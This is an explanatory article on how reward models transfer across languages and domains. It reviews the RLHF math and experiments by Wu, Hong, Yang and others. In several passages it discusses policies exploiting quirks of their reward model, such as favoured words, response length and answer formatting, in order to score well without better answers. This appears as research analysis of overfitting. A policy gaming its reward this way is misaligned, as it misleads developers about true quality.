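# Reward Models Across Languages and Domains: What Transfers and Why

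## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers train it on preferences. People, or sometimes another language model, compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores mostly agree with those marks. Developers then use the scores to train a second language model, the policy, which writes the responses that users read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

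Preference data is expensive to collect, and most of the effort has gone into English. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked model outputs for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts, and over 96% of the data was English. A developer who wants a reward model for a Korean assistant, or for one that answers mathematics questions, can collect new preference data in Korean or from mathematicians. It is cheaper to reuse an existing reward model and hope that its judgments carry over to the new language or domain. They often do, at least in part, and researchers call this transfer.

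### From preference pairs to a score

The starting point is a pretrained language model, called the backbone. For any text the backbone computes a list of a few thousand numbers, the hidden state or representation, from which it would ordinarily predict the next word. To make a reward model, developers replace the layer that makes this prediction with a much smaller one, the reward head, which multiplies the hidden state by a vector of weights w and sums the result:

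r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and h(x, y) is the hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard design and gives code for it. The head takes the hidden state at the last token, after the backbone has processed the prompt and the whole response. The head is tiny compared with the backbone, so nearly everything a score can depend on must already be in the hidden state. Training usually changes both parts, though. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats both the backbone's parameters and the head as trainable.

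The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing through by the numerator turns this into a function of the score difference alone:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

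Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two responses get equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore changes the weights much more on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order than on pairs it already separates well.

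Raters often rank more than two responses at once. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a reward model's low accuracy on human preferences may partly reflect disagreement among the raters.

Some datasets label single responses as good or bad instead of comparing responses. Training on these labels minimises a pointwise loss, −[z log σ(r) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r))], where z is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. A score of zero then marks the border between good and bad, so the absolute level of the scores is meaningful. The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix this level because, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. OpenAI's team therefore had to set it by hand for InstructGPT, shifting the reward scores so that the human-written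 answers averaged zero before reinforcement learning began.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning the policy itself changes. Training raises the probability of responses that score well, subject to a penalty for moving away from the model it started from:

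maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses, π, has drifted from that of the starting model, π_ref. The number β sets how strongly this drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text somewhat like its training data, and without a penalty the policy will find odd responses that the reward model scores too highly. The usual algorithm for training the policy is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

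A third route avoids reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that developers can fit a policy directly to preference pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Developers who have many human-labelled pairs don't need a separate reward model, but when human labels are lacking, a reward model can supply the pairs. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) sampled four responses to each prompt, scored them, and used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected.

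Best-of-n, KL-penalised reinforcement learning and DPO labelling all compare responses to the same prompt, so a shift in score shared by every response to a prompt does no harm. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for the reinforcement learning objective, two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. The other two uses depend only on the order of the responses, which the shift doesn't change.

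### Source and target

The source is the language or subject of the preference data, and the target is the language or subject in which developers use the reward model. Transfer is zero-shot when the reward model was trained on no preference labels from the target. For instance, *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on ratings of summaries in one language and used them to improve policies that summarise in another.

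To say whether such a model does well one needs something to compare it with. The natural comparison is a target-trained reward model, built in the same way from preference data in the target itself. Between languages there is also a middle course called translate-train: machine-translate the source preference data into the target language and train a fresh reward model on the translation. (Between subjects it has no obvious counterpart. Nobody can translate a preference about a poem into one about a proof.)

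These comparisons are easy to confuse. Wu and colleagues had human ratings in each of their languages, so their target-trained models learned from native judgments, and they tested translate-train separately. Hong and colleagues machine-translated 86,000 English preference examples into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, so their target-trained models are also translate-train models. If an English reward model beats one of those, its advantage may come partly from training on clean English text rather than machine translations, so the result is weaker than beating a model trained on Korean speakers' own preferences.

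Researchers had good reason to expect transfer before anyone tested it on reward models. From about 2019 on, they had repeatedly fine-tuned multilingual pretrained models on a task in one language and found that the models could do it in others. A reward model is also fine-tuned on a task, telling good responses from bad. Wu and colleagues say the expectation assumes that the backbone can handle both languages and that translation preserves quality, so that a good English answer is still good in Spanish. They consider the assumption about quality easy to grant, except for culture-specific questions, where judgments may differ between languages.

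### A worked example

Suppose that a hidden state has only two entries. The first records the quality of the response. The second depends only on the language of the response, and is 1 for English and −3 for Korean. Suppose also that training on English pairs has produced the weights w = (2, 0.5). Take a better and a worse response in each language, with the same two quality values:

| Response | Hidden state (quality, language) | Score |
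|---|---|---|
| English, better | (1.5, 1) | 3.5 |
| English, worse | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| Korean, better | (1.5, −3) | 1.5 |
| Korean, worse | (0.5, −3) | −0.5 |

Each Korean score is 2 points lower than its English counterpart. Within each language, the better response still scores exactly 2 points higher, because both responses have the same language entry, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The reward model therefore ranks the Korean pair correctly, with the same confidence (0.88) as the English pair, though its training data included no Korean preferences.

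Training on English pairs cannot change the weight of 0.5 on the language entry. The update to w from any pair is proportional to the difference between the two hidden states, which is (1, 0) for the English pair, so the second weight stays at its initial value. The offset affects neither the Bradley–Terry loss during training nor the ranking afterwards, because both depend only on the difference between the two scores, where the offset cancels.

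That immunity covers only comparisons within one language. In the table, the better Korean response scores no higher than the worse English one. If a policy answers a Korean prompt with some responses in Korean and some in English, the English ones start with a 2-point advantage, so a poor answer in the wrong language can win. Pointwise use of the same scores, with a cutoff at zero, would class the worse Korean response as bad and the English response of equal quality as good.

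Filtering a mixed dataset by score has the same problem. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) considers the general case, where the offset depends on the prompt and not specifically on its language. It shows that such an offset doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry loss, pair accuracy or any best-of-n choice, but can change which responses remain when a developer keeps the top 30% of a pool drawn from many prompts. The paper's experiments also indicate how loosely score levels are fixed. A cutoff that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer, a set of rated responses, kept 46 to 60% on its successor, HelpSteer2, for five of the six main reward models.

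Some offsets, however, reflect real differences in quality. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the reward model's average for that prompt, estimated from separate responses, the selected responses got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts had drawn better answers, and the offset partly reflected this. Their experiments did not compare languages, so whether the same holds for offsets between languages is an open question.

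The example also assumes that quality is encoded in the same entry of the hidden state in Korean as in English, which is the assumption most in need of evidence. If only 40% of a quality difference shows up there for Korean text, the gap between the two Korean responses shrinks from 2 points to 0.8. The order is still right, but other influences on the score could reverse it more easily. If no quality difference showed up in that entry, the English-trained weights would rank Korean pairs at random. How far real backbones share such quality directions across languages is an empirical question.

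### Two measures of success

Researchers judge transfer in two ways. The first is ranking accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the better response a higher score on pairs from the target where the better response is known. Razin and colleagues, who define the measure formally, count a tie as half a success, so a model that scores at random or gives every response the same score gets 50%. Ranking accuracy is easy to compute, and the 2-point shift in the example doesn't affect it.

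The other measure is whether the scores improve a policy in the target language or domain. Researchers align a policy with the transferred reward model, by any of the three routes above, and have a judge compare its responses with those of a baseline, often the same policy before alignment. The win rate is the share of comparisons the aligned policy wins, and against the unaligned policy 50% means no improvement. The judge may be a person or a large language model. Using a large language model adds a source of error that ranking accuracy on human-labelled pairs does not have.

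There is surprisingly little evidence that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy, even within one language. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compares accuracy with the results of policy training. In one group of eight strong reward models, accuracy ranges from 55.5 to 68.5%, but the policies trained with PPO all score nearly the same, between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best of them came from the least accurate reward model. For generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of returning a number, *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and later policy performance across three benchmarks. On one of the three, the accuracies all fell between 73 and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation, so I don't think these figures show that accuracy is irrelevant.

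Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 1, a gap of 2 points multiplies the odds of the better response by about 7.4, and a gap of 0.8 points by about 2.2. The example's full-strength and weakened Korean reward models rank the pair identically, but the full-strength one moves the policy much further. The two are equivalent for best-of-n, which uses only the order. Experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) are consistent with this explanation. Either low accuracy or a low spread of scores over the policy's responses could spoil the training, and the most accurate reward model was not always the most effective. A wide spread did not make up for poor accuracy either. The reward model with the widest spread produced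 the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in true quality.

Accuracy is also measured on a fixed set of pairs, whereas a policy in training produces its own responses, which may look quite different. Both gaps between the measures can widen when the reward model was trained on another language. Wu and colleagues ranked source languages by accuracy on target-language summaries and by the win rates of the resulting policies, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.1.

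## Does a reward model trained in one language improve a model that writes in another?

A reward model trained in one language usually improves a model that writes in another, at least for summaries and chat replies in widely used languages. The evidence is mainly win rates, because ranking accuracy is too unreliable to settle the question. Wu and colleagues, who published at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, appear to have been the first to test this systematically, and much of the direct evidence still comes from their experiments.

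### The experiment

The summarization experiments used Seahorse, a dataset of summaries with human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Each language had its own reward model, trained on 14,031 ratings for English and between 7,679 and 8,741 for each of the others. Both the reward models and the policies were built on mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters.

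The dialogue experiments used OpenAssistant, a collection of chat transcripts in which people marked the better of two replies. Only three languages had enough data: English with 22,076 training pairs, Spanish with 13,714 and Russian with 2,627. The base model was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model.

Each policy first learned its task through supervised fine-tuning on examples in its own language. Wu and colleagues then aligned it with each language's reward model in turn, using best-of-64 sampling or PPO, and measured its win rate against the unaligned policy. PPO hardly worked on OpenAssistant even when the reward model and the policy shared a language, as the dataset's creators had also found, so the dialogue results that matter come from best-of-64.

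The judges were the target-language reward models, two large language models (PaLM-2-L and GPT-4), and people who described themselves as native or advanced speakers. People judged only English and Spanish outputs, with 250 comparisons per language pair for PPO and 100 for best-of-64. On summaries, the two language models agreed with people 62 to 69% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (63% in English and 67% in Spanish). The automatic judgments are therefore usable, though noisy.

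### How much the policies improved

The table gives PaLM-2-L's win rates, in percent, for best-of-64 summaries. Each row is the language of the reward model and each column the language of the policy.

| Reward model | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| English | 56.4 | 55.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
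| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 58.0 |

In 26 of the 30 cross-language pairs, the aligned policy beat the unaligned one. All four failures paired a Russian or Vietnamese reward model with a German or English policy. The size of the gain depended more on the policy's language than on the reward model's. Russian summaries improved a lot with any of the six reward models, but English summaries barely improved even with the English reward model.

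People were a little more favourable. They preferred all 20 cross-language summarization policies to the unaligned versions, with win rates from 51.9 to 67.4%. The lowest win rates differ from 50% by much less than the margin of error, which is about 10 points for 100 comparisons.

The study's best-known figure, that people preferred aligned models in "up to >70%" of cases, comes from a single language pair. When a Spanish reward model chose among English chat replies, the win rate with human judges was 71.4%, again on 100 comparisons. For the same pair, the win rate was 59.1% with PaLM-2-L as the judge and 50.7% with GPT-4, which is close to the 50% that would mean no improvement. When an English reward model chose among Spanish replies, the win rate with human judges was 52.0%. Cross-language alignment typically gives a win rate closer to 60% than 70%.

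### Translating the ratings, and translating the examples

Translate-train, which trains reward models on machine-translated ratings, did slightly worse than direct transfer, which uses a reward model directly across languages. Over the same 30 pairs, their average win rates were 57.5% and 58.8%. Direct transfer also requires training fewer reward models, since one serves every target language.

However, the 1.3-point gap varies widely by source language, and about three-quarters of it comes from English. The English reward model averaged 64.7% on the other five languages, while reward models trained on translations of the English ratings averaged 58.7%. With Russian as the source, translate-train scored about 2 points higher. A developer who starts from English data has a fair reason to skip translation, but the experiment doesn't support a general rule.

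Translation did far more damage at the earlier stage. Wu and colleagues also replaced the policy's target-language examples with machine-translated English ones, as a developer would have to do in a language with no examples. Best-of-64 with the English reward model did not make up for the loss. Win rates against the original unaligned policies ranged from 14.4% for German to 47.1% for Turkish.

Translation errors were only part of the cause, because the English examples also came from different kinds of text. PPO did better, with win rates above 50% in four of the five languages but only 28.8% in German. Best-of-n can only pick from what the policy writes, so a good reward model helps little if all 64 summaries are poor.

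### Why would a foreign reward model do better than a native one?

Surprisingly, the policy did better with another language's reward model than with its own language's in 17 of the 30 cross-language pairs in the table. Turkish summaries, for instance, won 67.2% of comparisons when the policy used the English reward model and 60.4% when it used the Turkish one.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy can more easily exploit the quirks of a reward model trained in its own language. If Turkish raters happened to like summaries containing certain words, for example, the Turkish reward model would learn to score those words highly, and a Turkish policy could raise its score by using them without writing better summaries. The English reward model has quirks too, but they concern English words, which a Turkish policy rarely writes. On this account, the language mismatch acts like a regularizer,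 a constraint that keeps training from fitting accidents of the data.

To look for such quirks, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from only the words in a summary, ignoring their order. This bag-of-words regression explained 65% of the variance in scores when the summaries were in the reward model's own language and 63% when they were in another. The difference is in the predicted direction but slight.

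Wu and colleagues' other evidence also has more than one possible explanation. The target-language reward models, used as judges, favoured same-language alignment more than PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 did. This would be expected under any explanation, because those judges had learned from the same ratings as the reward models they were judging. Wu and colleagues also cite the weaker results of translate-train. A translated reward model learns from the same ratings as the original but attaches them to words the policy uses, so it should be easier to exploit. However, translation errors would also lower its win rates, as they acknowledge, and the Russian results show the opposite pattern.

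The win rates allow a more direct test, because cross-language pairs should have higher win rates on average if mismatched languages protected the policy. In the table, the six same-language pairs average 58.7% and the 30 cross-language pairs average 58.8%. Every language counts equally as source and as target in both averages, so an unusually good reward model or easy target can't be hiding an effect. With GPT-4 as judge, the averages are 58.6% for same-language pairs and 58.4% for cross-language pairs. For PPO, which gives a policy more room to exploit its reward model, GPT-4's judgments average 59.0% and 58.4%, respectively.

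So there is no average advantage to explain. A protective effect might still exist and happen to cancel the accuracy lost in transfer, but a simpler reading is that some reward models are better than others in every language. The English reward model beat the native one in all five other languages, averaging 64.7% against 59.3%. The remaining foreign reward models averaged 59.6% in those languages, about the same as the native ones. No foreign reward model beat the English one on English summaries.

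English also had over 60% more ratings than any other language, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have had more annotators and more careful ones. Retraining the English reward model on about 8,000 ratings would show how much of its lead comes from having more ratings.

Some of the human judgments do support the overfitting explanation. After PPO, people gave the foreign reward model a higher win rate than the native one in 8 of 10 comparisons. After best-of-64, which gives less opportunity to exploit the reward model, they did so in only 3 of 10. But the foreign model's average advantage after PPO was about 1.4 points, and each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the explanation remains plausible but mostly untested.

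### What failed to predict success

Wu and colleagues looked for predictors that a developer could use to choose a reward model for a new language, but found none that worked.

A reward model's accuracy on the target language's ratings was a poor predictor of how good a policy it would produce, with a rank correlation of only 0.1 (Kendall's tau). The English reward model classified 62.2% of German summaries correctly and the German one 71.0%, yet the English one produced the better German policy. The English model also produced the better Turkish policy, although its accuracy on Turkish summaries was 66.5% and the Turkish model's was 73.2%.

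The accuracy measure may be partly responsible. Seahorse has ratings of individual summaries, so accuracy there measures how well a reward model separates good summaries from bad ones using a fixed cutoff. A constant offset in the English reward model's German scores would lower that accuracy without changing any best-of-64 choice.

A language's frequency in the pretraining data was no better at predicting how well it worked as a source. Russian is the second most common of the six languages in mT5's training text, but it was the weakest source for best-of-64. It is also the only one of the six not written in the Latin alphabet, but one language is too few to establish a pattern.

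Grammatical similarity did not predict better transfer either. Wu and colleagues checked 123 features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of how languages differ in sound and grammar, to see whether transfer was better between languages that shared a feature. Four were significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

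They also found no clear relation between win rates and how far PPO had moved each policy from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. But the Russian policies hardly moved, with divergences of 0.01 to 0.15, compared with 1.26 to 4.37 for the Vietnamese policies. The Russian win rates after PPO were only 50.0 to 52.5% with GPT-4 as the judge. When used for best-of-64, the same reward models had produced larger gains in Russian than in any other target language, so the weak PPO results probably reflect the training procedure and not a failure of transfer.

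A reward model that worked well for one target language usually worked well for the others, so its performance on other targets was the best practical guide to choosing one. English was most often the best source. Adding German ratings to the English ones changed win rates by no more than a point for any target. But a source's ranking can depend on the method. By GPT-4's judgment, the Vietnamese reward model was the second-weakest source for best-of-64 and the strongest for PPO.

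### Could the reward models be measuring length?

People often prefer longer replies, and length is easy to measure in any language. A reward model that had learned little besides length could therefore seem to transfer across languages. Wu and colleagues compared their reward models with a rule that always picks the longer reply or always picks the shorter one, whichever works better on the training data.

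On dialogue, five of the nine combinations of reward model and target language did worse than the rule, which chose the preferred reply 66.1% of the time in English, 68.1% in Spanish and 71.1% in Russian. The English reward model did better than the rule in all three languages, with 68.4%, 68.4% and 76.3%. The Spanish one did slightly worse than the rule in English and Spanish, and the Russian one did worse in all three languages, including Russian.

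The reward models agreed with the length rule on 72.6% of pairs, compared with about 56.6% expected from two scorers with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. Length, or something correlated with it, clearly influenced the scores, though a reward model that measured only length would have agreed with the rule every time.

On summaries, however, the length rule was hardly better than always guessing the more common rating, and the reward models beat it in 27 of the 30 cross-language pairs. Length therefore can't explain the transfer on summaries, though it may explain a good part of the transfer on dialogue.

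### Taking the reward from an English-aligned policy

Later researchers have dropped the separate reward model. A policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward, the log-ratio that DPO uses in place of a reward model's score. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues used this reward to transfer English preferences to other languages.

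They started from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that had been through DPO on English preferences only. That training had already helped in other languages. Win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from about 3% to between 12 and 14% in Spanish, Russian, German and French. (Because the opponent here is a much stronger model, 50% does not mark the point of no improvement.)

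Yang and colleagues then translated 3,000 English prompts into the four languages and had the policy write ten responses to each. They scored each response y with

score = β log(π(y | x_en) / π_ref(y | x_en)) − α · length(y)

where x_en is the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to answer in the target language. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, and another round of DPO trained the policy on these pairs. They did all this twice. The last term penalizes length, with α set so that the chosen and rejected responses were about equally long.

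After two rounds, the win rates in the four languages were between 23 and 26%. Part of the gain still comes from longer answers, since the average response grew from 1,695 to 2,255 characters despite the penalty. A length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the effect of the judge's preference for longer answers, rose less, from 10–12% to 17–18%. The method also worked in Bengali, where the ordinary win rate rose from 4.4 to 14.1%, and in Thai, where it rose from 14.2 to 29.6%. The gain in Swahili was small, from 3.4 to 6.3%.

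The English prompt mattered a great deal. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) after one round with each of three ways of scoring the same kind of response.

| Scoring | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| English prompt, response as written | 14.5 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| Target-language prompt, response as written | 12.6 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 15.7 |
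| English prompt, response translated into English | 8.7 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 7.1 |

The setup in the third row, with prompt and response both in the target language, is closest to what Wu and colleagues did. It helped clearly in French, slightly in Spanish and hardly at all in Russian or German. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to how good the policy already was in each language, but the four starting scores are within 1.4 points of one another, a small range from which to infer a trend. Translating the responses into English before scoring made the policy worse in all four languages, perhaps because translation distorts the response and the implicit reward depends on its exact wording.

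They also checked how often GPT-4o agreed with each score about which response was better, using 100 pairs per language. Outside English, agreement was 61 to 69% with the English prompt, 54 to 57% with the target-language prompt and 46 to 48% after translation. For a conventional reward model trained on multilingual preferences, it was 61 to 63%. With so few pairs, it is hard to tell whether the English-prompt score did better than the conventional model. The pairs were also the ones the English-prompt score had ranked furthest apart, which may have favoured that score.

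One might have expected implicit rewards to transfer badly. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models and ordinary ones, which have a reward head, on the same English preferences and from the same six backbones. They tested both on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish, and the ordinary models were more accurate in most comparisons.

In a simpler test, with a few hand-written answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, ordinary and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models stayed at 100% and the implicit ones dropped to about 2%. This is because an implicit reward is a probability of particular words, so training that makes one wording more likely can make another wording of the same answer less likely. An ordinary model's reward head works from the hidden state, where the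 two wordings may be similar. Yang and colleagues' results show that an implicit reward can still be useful across languages, but a reward head on the same backbone might have done better.

### Evidence from newer models and native speakers

GPT-4 or GPT-4o judged the results that Yang and colleagues report. Wu and colleagues studied models that are small and old by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated their study with current models and human judges. Hong and colleagues tested transfer differently, using English reward models to label pairs for DPO.

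*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment with native speakers, which was in Norwegian. The reward came from Mistral Nemo 12B, a chat model prompted to grade responses, rather than from a reward model trained on preferences. The policy learned Norwegian in pretraining and was then trained on 1,000 English examples. During reinforcement learning, it trained only on its own Norwegian responses, which the chat model graded after being given an English reference answer.

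Five native Norwegian speakers judged the model trained with reinforcement learning more fluent than the same model fine-tuned on machine-translated answers, with a win rate of 67.5%. Its win rate against the chat model that had graded it was 91.8%. Samuel and colleagues then repeated the training with eight different graders. On an automatic scale from 0 to 100, the graders' own fluency in Norwegian ranged from 39 to 84, while the trained models all scored between 92 and 94. The correlation between the graders' fluency and the trained models' fluency was 0.067.

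The speakers rated only fluency, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy's answers were better in other ways. But it helps explain why a reward model trained in another language can work at all. The grader only has to pick the better of the policy's own responses, without writing any Norwegian itself, and the policy keeps the fluency it got from pretraining. Translated examples do more harm because the policy learns to imitate them, which fits the losses Wu and colleagues saw when they translated the examples for supervised fine-tuning.

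Unlike a transferred reward model, two other recent methods need English text alongside the target language during training. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on parallel preference pairs, ranking English and target-language responses together. *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model* (2025) proposes a reward for matching the meaning of a good English answer.

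English may not be the best source for newer models, either. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train nine base models on reasoning tasks, each in one language, and tested them in others. Training in the target language was nearly always best, and English was often not the best substitute. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. These experiments test how the policy's own reasoning skill transfers, not a reward model's preferences, so they don't overturn the finding that English reward models transfer well.

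## Can an English reward model outrank one trained in the target language?

An English reward model can outrank one trained in the target language, at least when the target-language training data is machine-translated from the English data. When native speakers supply the labels, there is less evidence, and the clearest result favours the native labels.

Hong and colleagues reported the first finding in October 2024 and presented it at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025. They tested whether the transfer that Wu and colleagues had found for summaries and short chats would hold for newer models and harder tasks.

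### English text against translations of it

Hong and colleagues took 86,000 English training examples from five preference datasets covering safety, helpfulness and general instructions, and used the translation model X-ALMA to translate them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained one reward model per language on each of two small multilingual backbones, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The five reward models on each backbone therefore learned from the same examples and labels, with only the language changed.

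The test was RewardBench, a set of English response pairs in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). Hong and colleagues translated this set too. The table gives average ranking accuracy over the four categories, in percent.

| Test language | Llama, target-trained | Llama, English-trained | Lead | Qwen, target-trained | Qwen, English-trained | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
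| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | +4.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 | +2.6 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | +6.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 | +3.2 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | +4.3 | 68.5 | 72.8 | +4.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | +4.6 | 69.4 | 72.2 | +2.8 |

English-trained reward models have higher average accuracy than target-language ones in all eight comparisons, and Hong and colleagues call English a "lingua franca" for reward models. But the results vary widely by category. On the Chinese test, the English-trained Llama model was 26.7 points more accurate than the Chinese-trained one in reasoning but 14.0 points less accurate in chat. The English-trained Qwen model was 16.9 points more accurate in reasoning and 11.1 points less accurate in chat.

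Without the reasoning category, the English reward models would lead by 3.1 to 4.9 points in Italian, 1.8 to 3.5 in Spanish and 1.4 to 1.7 in Korean. In Chinese, the models trained in the target language would lead by 2.8 points on Llama and 1.8 on Qwen.

The lead also shrinks with a larger backbone. An appendix reports the same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with every combination of training and test language:

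| Training language | English test | Spanish test | Italian test | Korean test | Chinese test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.9 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Spanish | 87.5 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| Italian | 86.5 | 80.5 | 79.1 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Korean | 85.8 | 78.4 | 76.7 | 72.7 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 83.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 72.3 | 69.6 |

Here the English-trained model scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than the one trained in the target language in Italian, Korean and Chinese, but 0.9 points lower in Spanish. The model trained on machine-translated Spanish outscored the English-trained one on three of the four translated tests. The Chinese-trained model scored lowest of the five on every test, including the Chinese one.

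### Is the advantage English, or clean text?

One would expect a reward model to do best in the language it was trained on. In this experiment that home advantage is close to zero. Consider only the four translated languages, so that every reward model learned from machine translations. On the 7B backbone, reward models average 75.6% in their own language and 75.2% in the other three. On the smaller backbones they do slightly worse at home, with 70.2% against 70.5% for Llama and 72.3% against 72.9% for Qwen. (Each language counts equally as training and test language in these averages.)

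On Llama, English training beats target-language training by 4.8 points on average and training on another translated language by 4.6, so matching the target language gave little advantage for the English-trained models to overcome. An obvious possible explanation for why the English-trained 3B models are better overall is that English was the only training text that had not been translated.

Hong and colleagues prefer another explanation, that training on English changes the backbone's hidden states least. Their experiment can't separate this from the effect of translation, because English is both the only untranslated language and probably the one these backbones handle best (only 8% of Llama 3's pretraining text was multilingual). One test would be to translate the English data into Chinese and back, then train an English reward model on the result. If that model lost the lead, translation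 would be the cause.

Translation should do the most damage in reasoning. A clumsy sentence rarely changes which of two chat replies is better, but altering a variable name or a formula can turn a correct solution into a wrong one that is still labeled as the better response. Consistent with this, the 3B reward models trained on translations fell furthest behind the English-trained ones in reasoning on the original English RewardBench, by an average of 15 points on Llama and 11 on Qwen. However, these models were also being tested outside their training language, so translation may not be the whole cause.

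Strangely, the Chinese-trained Llama model ranked 86.6% of the English reasoning pairs correctly but only 52.6% of the Chinese ones, hardly better than guessing. It could clearly judge reasoning in English, so the problem must be how it handled the translated Chinese text. Flaws in the test may explain some of the drop, because a garbled program in a test pair makes the official answer meaningless. The English-trained model's accuracy also fell on the Chinese version, from 95.5% to 79.3%.

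RewardBench's mathematics pairs also have a formatting flaw. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the correct solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore rank these pairs correctly by favouring boxed answers, without checking any mathematics. English training data would preserve such formatting, but translation might not, so some of the reasoning gap could come from differences in recognising the format.

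In Hong and colleagues' experiment, neither the text nor the labels originated in the target languages. They drew the training set from 108,000 examples, 60,000 of which had labels from ArmoRM, a reward model trained in English. None of the target-trained models learned from a Korean speaker's judgment of a Korean response, so the experiment doesn't show how English preferences compare with native ones. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) doesn't show this either, because its Korean, Thai and Chinese preferences are also machine translations of English ones.

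### Does the more accurate reward model give a better policy?

Benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to a reward model's usefulness in training, so Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to label training data for a policy. They translated 10,000 prompts into each target language, had either the English reward model or the one trained in the target language label Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses, and trained Qwen on the resulting pairs with DPO.

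To test the policies they used Multilingual AlpacaEval, a set of 805 translated prompts, with GPT-4o comparing each policy's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. Labels from the English reward model raised the win rate in all four languages, by as much as 9.3 points in Spanish. They gave better policies than labels from the target-trained reward model in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and equally good ones in Chinese. (The paper's introduction puts the average gain at 9.5%, which is either a relative increase or a mistake, since an average cannot exceed the largest gain.)

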